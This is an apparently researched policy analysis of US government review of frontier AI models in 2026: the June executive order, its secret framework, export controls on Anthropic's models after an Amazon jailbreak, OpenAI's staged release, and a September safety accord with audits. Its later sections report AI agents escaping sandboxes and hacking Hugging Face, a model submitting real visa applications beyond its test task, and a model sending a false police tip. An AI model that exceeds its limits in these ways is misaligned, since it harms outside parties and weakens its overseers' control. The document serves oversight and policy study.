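### What the clause against licensing leaves open

Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, applies only to what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

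The clause also does not prevent a later order or statute from making the review compulsory. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written for the law firm Skadden, note that the framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Sacks feared this, and his prediction is reasonable because a mandatory system would be much easier to set up once the government had built a test and a secure place to run it.

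### Software flaws and prosecutions

Two other parts of the order affect developers. The first is a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Developers can join voluntarily, and their models are likely to do much of the searching. Without coordination, several companies could scan the same software and flood its maintainers with duplicate reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

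Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crime, and its obvious targets are hackers, but it also mentions people who employ "AI agents to unlawfully access data". Developers have had roughly similar accidents. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and that Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents of its own. The main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, so it would be hard to prosecute a company over a test that went wrong.

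### The framework of August 2026

A White House official told Semafor that agencies finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. According to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The order had told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Semafor reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before that day. Officials may have consulted them earlier without showing them a text.

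What outsiders know of the contents comes almost entirely from unnamed people at or near those meetings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
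- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, instead of a single office.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. This makes sense for testing, because a model's abilities and safeguards can change late in development, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems.

The order's only criterion is cyber capability above a classified threshold, but the reported definition refers to "national security risks", which could also include biological weapons. The sources may have been summarising loosely. If they were accurate, the agencies have widened the range of risks that can qualify a model for review and narrowed the kinds of model the review covers.

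The order does not mention open-weight models, whose weights developers publish for anyone to download and run. The framework narrows the scope by excluding them, according to Axios, and also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in a second *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

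Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block certain uses or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open-weight models therefore seem to need a check before release more than closed ones do. But there are practical reasons to exclude them. Many of the strongest come from China, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about. A review that covered only American open-weight models could slow them down while their Chinese competitors released freely.

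### The decision not to publish it

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on the day of the meetings that only participating companies would see the framework's details. The order does not require the framework to be published, although it classifies only the benchmarking process. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

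In June, officials had already told CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), a senator wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, about reports of this instruction.

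Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the text. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that he had not.

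In mid-September the government released 132 pages in response to the lawsuit, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining the clearinghouse (which officials call GOLD EAGLE), the documents that identify trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

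On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government did provide an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which is probably the framework for reviewing the world's most capable models or a very late draft of it.

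The government cited three exemptions for that document, which broadly protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal government deliberations. The deliberations exemption looks weak if the document is final, since it is not meant for policies that agencies have adopted. The exemption for classified information will be harder for Protect Democracy to overcome, because judges usually defer to agencies about what needs to be classified. The White House appears not to have published the framework by early December 2026.

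### Who checks the NSA, and who can be a partner

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark overlooks a type of attack, or the threshold is too high, no outside expert is able to notice. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

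This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would do less about the concentration of authority, because the proposed centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check. It would also take time, and the review can last at most 30 days, but Liu considers the delay manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts.

The lack of criteria for trusted partners may be the more serious problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledged that helping to choose partners lets officials pick winners and losers, and that organisations left out may be less prepared for new attacks. The White House says it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but whoever receives a powerful model early gains an advantage over competitors, whatever officials intend. Smaller developers have a related complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Washington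 is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

The Center for American Progress gives a more alarming example, in which the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The developer would have to agree, since under the order it chooses partners jointly with the government. But the public would have no way to find out, because neither the criteria nor the list of partners is public.

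Liu proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law requiring disclosure and court review whenever a model is restricted. Such a law would be much more durable than NIST criteria but would take much longer to put in place.

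Conner (2026) also notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework lets developers share models with foreign governments. Britain, for example, has its own institute for testing frontier models, and a developer that wants both governments to examine a model needs to know whether the American terms allow it.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The White House declined to comment to Axios on its decision, and Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security. Officials would have clear reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks could reveal which attacks the NSA thinks possible and which systems it worries about. A developer that knew the tasks could also train a model to score just below the threshold, or to do well on them, and the scores would then be a poor measure of the model's abilities.

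These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. An attacker gains nothing from learning how a company applies for review, what makes an organisation eligible for early access or which agency hears a complaint. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". In *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators suggested separating the two kinds of information. They asked the administration to explain its standards within 30 days in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

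Speed is a better argument for the order's general approach. A developer that takes part may release its model later than one that does not, and in a close race a delay of a few weeks can put it at a disadvantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that someone could sincerely think this outweighs the security benefit, though they disagree. An informal framework is also quick to create. BIS took more than ten months to propose a reporting rule under Biden's order and never finished it, while the agencies working under Trump's order completed their framework in 60 days and can presumably revise it as models improve.

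But the government could have moved this quickly without the secrecy. A voluntary framework does not have to go through the long process for binding regulations, so the agencies could have posted its unclassified parts online the day they finished it, as NIST routinely does with its guidance.

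## How voluntary has government review been in practice?

In the month after Trump signed the June 2026 order, the government twice limited who could use a leading American model. It used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. It then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers that officials had vetted. Neither step used the order's review framework, which agencies did not finish until August. There is no public sign that officials have delayed another release since July, but this is weak evidence because companies publish little about their dealings with the government.

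### The directive to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products that share one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

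The government had an opportunity to object before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours over several weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and that they had not objected.

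Officials acted after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called them on the evening of 11 June. Amazon's researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios pieced together the events of 12 June from unnamed people on both sides:

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.
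- At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.
- At about 5:30 p.m. Anthropic received a letter placing both models under export controls. (Anthropic gives the time as 5:21.)
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also threatened the company with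 criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which security staff do every day. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones found the same flaws Amazon had reported. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

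A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the directive would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated finding. Anthropic seems to have the better case on the technical question. Its results deserve some caution because it was testing its own product, but it named the rival models it used, so others could repeat the comparison. The government side's explanation also concerns Anthropic's response to a request more than what the model could do.

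### How an export letter can halt a domestic release

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Export rules normally apply to everyone who sells a listed item, but with an is-informed letter, BIS confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments before sending it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A chipmaker that receives one can stop shipping to those customers and keep selling to everyone else.

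Anthropic could not do this because the letter it received covered every foreign person, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Under the Commerce Department's theory, if a Brazilian student in Ohio asked Fable to check an essay, Anthropic's reply would be an export to Brazil.

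Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the letter took effect immediately. Any reply could therefore have been a violation, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access too, although Lutnick had not told the company to stop serving them. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach foreign military-intelligence users. Neither depends on the June order. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review both consider it novel to treat access to a model as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over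 it on 23 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The June order spreads its review across several agencies, but export law let one department take a model off the market worldwide in an afternoon.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, after what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense daily talks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the list at roughly 100 companies and agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored the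 model the next day.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see how the shutdown improved security.

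Anthropic also made promises about future models. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the company had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases" (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later Anthropic published its commitments. It would give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would also lend staff and computing power for the tests, report serious jailbreaks quickly and join the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws.

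Early access and the clearinghouse are voluntary under the order, but Anthropic committed to both while negotiating with a department that was deciding whether the company could sell its best model. Anthropic would probably have done some of this anyway, since it had worked with federal testers for nearly two years. Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as a way to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), a much broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

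### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because of this request. The request came from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and from the National Cyber Director's office. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

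Nobody involved appears to have cited a statute or issued a directive. Altman also spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Axios, paraphrasing a source, reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved the model". The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own assessment was milder. It said Sol, the most powerful of three GPT-5.6 models, had not reached the "critical" level for cyberattack in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

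On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. Publicly, OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company explained that it sent names and the government gave feedback. These descriptions are compatible, because feedback works as approval if a company drops every customer that officials object to. It is unknown whether officials objected to anyone.

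The June order would not have led to this restriction even if its framework had been ready, because its 30-day window ends when trusted partners get the model. OpenAI had already shown the model to officials, who were now asking the company to delay public release while partners used it.

The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Mitchell reported that a source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is unclear whether the changes were to the model, its safeguards or the terms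 of release.

The request may have delayed OpenAI's release by less than 13 days. The company had said that people would spend two more weeks testing the model for weaknesses before the full launch, so some of that work could have delayed the release anyway. Even so, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", and Altman told staff he had told the government the same.

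### Releases since July

The table shows what is public about government access to the main models released since the order. "Not public" means that neither the company nor the government appears to have disclosed the information by early December 2026.

| Model and general release | Government access before release | Delay or change |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (9 June, restored 1 July) | Tests of safeguards in the weeks before launch | Offline for about 18 days; stricter classifier |
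| GPT-5.6 (9 July) | Preview before 26 June, then CAISI tests | 13 days with vetted customers only; unspecified changes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September, in stages) | OpenAI said agencies would test it; dates not public | OpenAI slowed the release and restricted the strongest cyber abilities |
| Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Not public | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | Not public | No known delay; OpenAI changed a safeguard after private testing |
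| Gemini 4 (2026) | Not public | None known |

GPT-6 Astra, one of the later cases, was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyberattack. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under the standard they used in June, officials would have had more reason to intervene with Astra than with GPT-5.6.

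No government intervention in the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has come to light. OpenAI said before the launch that it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the slower release to OpenAI's own finding that Astra could reach the critical threshold. On 3 September the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying customers within days. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

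This resembles the government's June request that trusted organisations get access first and the public soon afterwards. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI anticipated what officials would want or its own safety rules led it to the same plan.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra without a limited preview. The model reached ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and OpenAI's service for developers at the same time (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The detailed public account of its testing comes from SecureBio, a private group that studies biological risks, in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received the model on 26 October, 22 days before the public. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied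 an updated version that refused every request in the test.

SecureBio published the dates of its access, the problem it found and the company's response, apparently without helping anyone misuse the model. The government could publish the same kinds of facts about its own reviews, but has not done so for any of the later models in the table.

Officials may well have tested Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 too. Anthropic's June commitments would cover Fable 5.2 if it materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and Google DeepMind had agreed in May to federal testing. But nobody outside the companies and the government can tell whether either model went through the framework's 30-day review, how many days officials had with it, or whether they asked for changes.

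### Could a developer refuse?

Several critics think that a developer with a very capable model has no real choice about government review. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in August that the White House runs a "soft compliance system" in which a company can't refuse once officials decide its model is a national security risk (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly said in Roytburg and Nolan's article that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules.

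The law firm Ropes & Gray expected the pressure to build more slowly. It warned in June that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations.

The critics' best evidence is what happened to Anthropic on 12 June. Officials asked the company that morning to withdraw a model, it declined, and by evening it was under a compulsory order. Anthropic had also let the government test the model's safeguards before launch, so taking part in a voluntary review had not protected it. OpenAI knew what had happened to its main rival when it received its own request less than two weeks later. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios.

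This evidence is limited because Anthropic refused to withdraw a product that officials considered an urgent threat, which is different from declining an early review. No developer is publicly known to have declined a review, so nobody knows how officials would respond. OpenAI began working with the administration on its release before the action against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

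Anthropic may also have been a special case. The Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling it out. That is less convincing as a full explanation because officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had no such dispute.

The administration denies that it runs a licensing system. After Axios reported the "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official also pointed to the June order's clause against mandatory licensing.

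Government review of GPT-5.6 seems to have been legally voluntary, because no known legal instrument stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. But an administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, so that the government could first harden its own defences. The same official said other existing models did not reach that level, so the pressure to submit to review seems to apply to only a few of the most capable models.

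The administration's security argument is stronger than its denial. In June officials faced models that could help attackers break into important systems, and had no finished test or process for handling them. A staged release of less than two weeks was a fairly small burden, and it gave them more time to check GPT-5.6. The argument is weaker for Fable 5, because that model was already public and withdrawing it cut off defenders along with everyone else.

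Members of Congress have asked for published standards. House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the action against Anthropic appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Gao reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House shortly before officials met companies on 4 August. This was probably the same letter that sought an unclassified explanation within 30 days. The senators asked what standards officials use to evaluate models, questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic, and called for Congress to pass transparent rules to replace changing White House instructions.

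The two companies that officials restricted want similar review processes. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process". Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. An agreed scale would have given officials and Anthropic the shared standard they lacked on 12 June for arguing about whether Amazon's finding was serious enough to justify a shutdown.

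## What have developers been asked to report and audit since September 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into computers outside their test environments. (An agent is a model with tools that let it carry out tasks by itself, such as running code or filling in web forms.) Since September, the Trump administration has asked developers to go beyond the June order by promptly reporting when a model exceeds its instructions and by hiring outside auditors to check the controls meant to prevent this. Neither request appears to rest on a statute, a contract or a published executive order.

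### The incidents behind the requests

In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software safely) in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that OpenAI later published a report on the hack and allowed an outside investigation. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack.

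A stranger but less harmful incident occurred at Anthropic, which told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, and disclosed it publicly in October.

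Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, not models outsmarting their developers. Thallam says the companies could have avoided these faults by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. This explanation seems right for the visa applications, since the model could send them only because its test environment let it reach a live website. But it is not very reassuring, because it means that leading developers failed to take ordinary precautions with some of their most capable systems.

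### The September accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The Next Web reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government test its models.

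The accord asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the authority to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
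3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Duball reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices.

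A company that breaks the accord therefore risks bad publicity and the administration's displeasure. The second risk is serious because the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic only three months earlier. A public promise can also have legal effects that the accord does not mention, since the FTC can sue a company that misleads consumers and investors can sue one that misleads them about its business. The greatest legal danger would probably come from falsely claiming to comply, rather than from failing to comply.

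In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law.

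### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. No executive order or memorandum creating it appears to be public, and neither does the charter its members adopted at their first official meeting on 15 October.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's undersecretary for research and engineering. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

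The charter gives the Force 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the count began on 15 October, the deadline is 12 February 2027. The Force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to report on AI's risks to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, its biosecurity and dual-use risks, and what the Force calls "model control and accountability".

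The White House said that the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the leaders divided the work, with Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, running a working group on the accord and Michael building a system for developers to report incidents.

### Auditors by 31 December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the Force met the six signatories. (The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule that the White House published that evening:

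| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

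Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies are also due to provide roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year, and that they will communicate with the Force through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. The wording on board meetings is the weakest, with the White House saying only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

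As of 6 December, neither the White House nor any of the six companies appears to have said publicly who has met these commitments. Some of the work is probably already done, since OpenAI and Anthropic have had safety teams for years and use outside testers. But testing a model is different from auditing a company's controls. SecureBio, for example, examined what GPT-6.2 Astra would help a user do. An auditor under the accord would need to check whether OpenAI's monitoring would notice an agent leaving its sandbox, and whether anyone would respond in time.

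Companies must hire an auditor by 31 December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The hiring deadline falls a month before the company's minimum standards are due. The auditor could help expose gaps early, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be assessing some of their own work.

Because the standards are internal, each company may also decide how demanding they are. Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are operating as intended, not whether they are good enough. For example, a company that decided to review its agents' activity logs once a month would pass if an auditor confirmed that staff did so, even though an agent could spend weeks inside someone else's network before anyone looked.

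Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a related gap in the accord, which does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and reports that state what the assessor did not examine. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor for Federal News Network, argues that rules would protect careful firms from cheaper, less thorough competitors.

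Both writers have a commercial interest, since formal requirements would bring business to established audit firms, and Desai's company sells this kind of assessment. Their point about the missing rules is still a good one. American law bars a listed company's financial auditor from selling it many kinds of consulting, and subjects the auditor to inspection by an outside board. The accord has no comparable rules for an AI developer's auditor. As reported, none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government, so outsiders may be unable to spot a poor audit.

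### The demand for immediate disclosure

The visa applications prompted the Force's first action, before it had adopted its charter. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that late notification, inadequate corrective action and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not say what the consequences would be.

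The demand is broad but imprecise. Michael's reporting system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, but it was still under development in mid-November. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, drew on a statute that could compel answers. There is no public sign that BIS has used that statute to ask about incidents.

Another Anthropic incident shows why "immediate" needs a definition. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic reported fairly quickly if the time is counted from discovery, but very late if it is counted from the incident itself. Counting from discovery is more practical, since companies can't report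 what they haven't noticed, but it gives the most time to companies that monitor their models least.

### The ten practices

The most detailed federal guidance on incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which came out on 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

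The document defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

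In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it. The Hugging Face hack was apparently both, because agents exceeded their limits and broke into another company's systems. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was not a control incident, because people deliberately got the model to misbehave, but the Force's broader reporting system would cover it.

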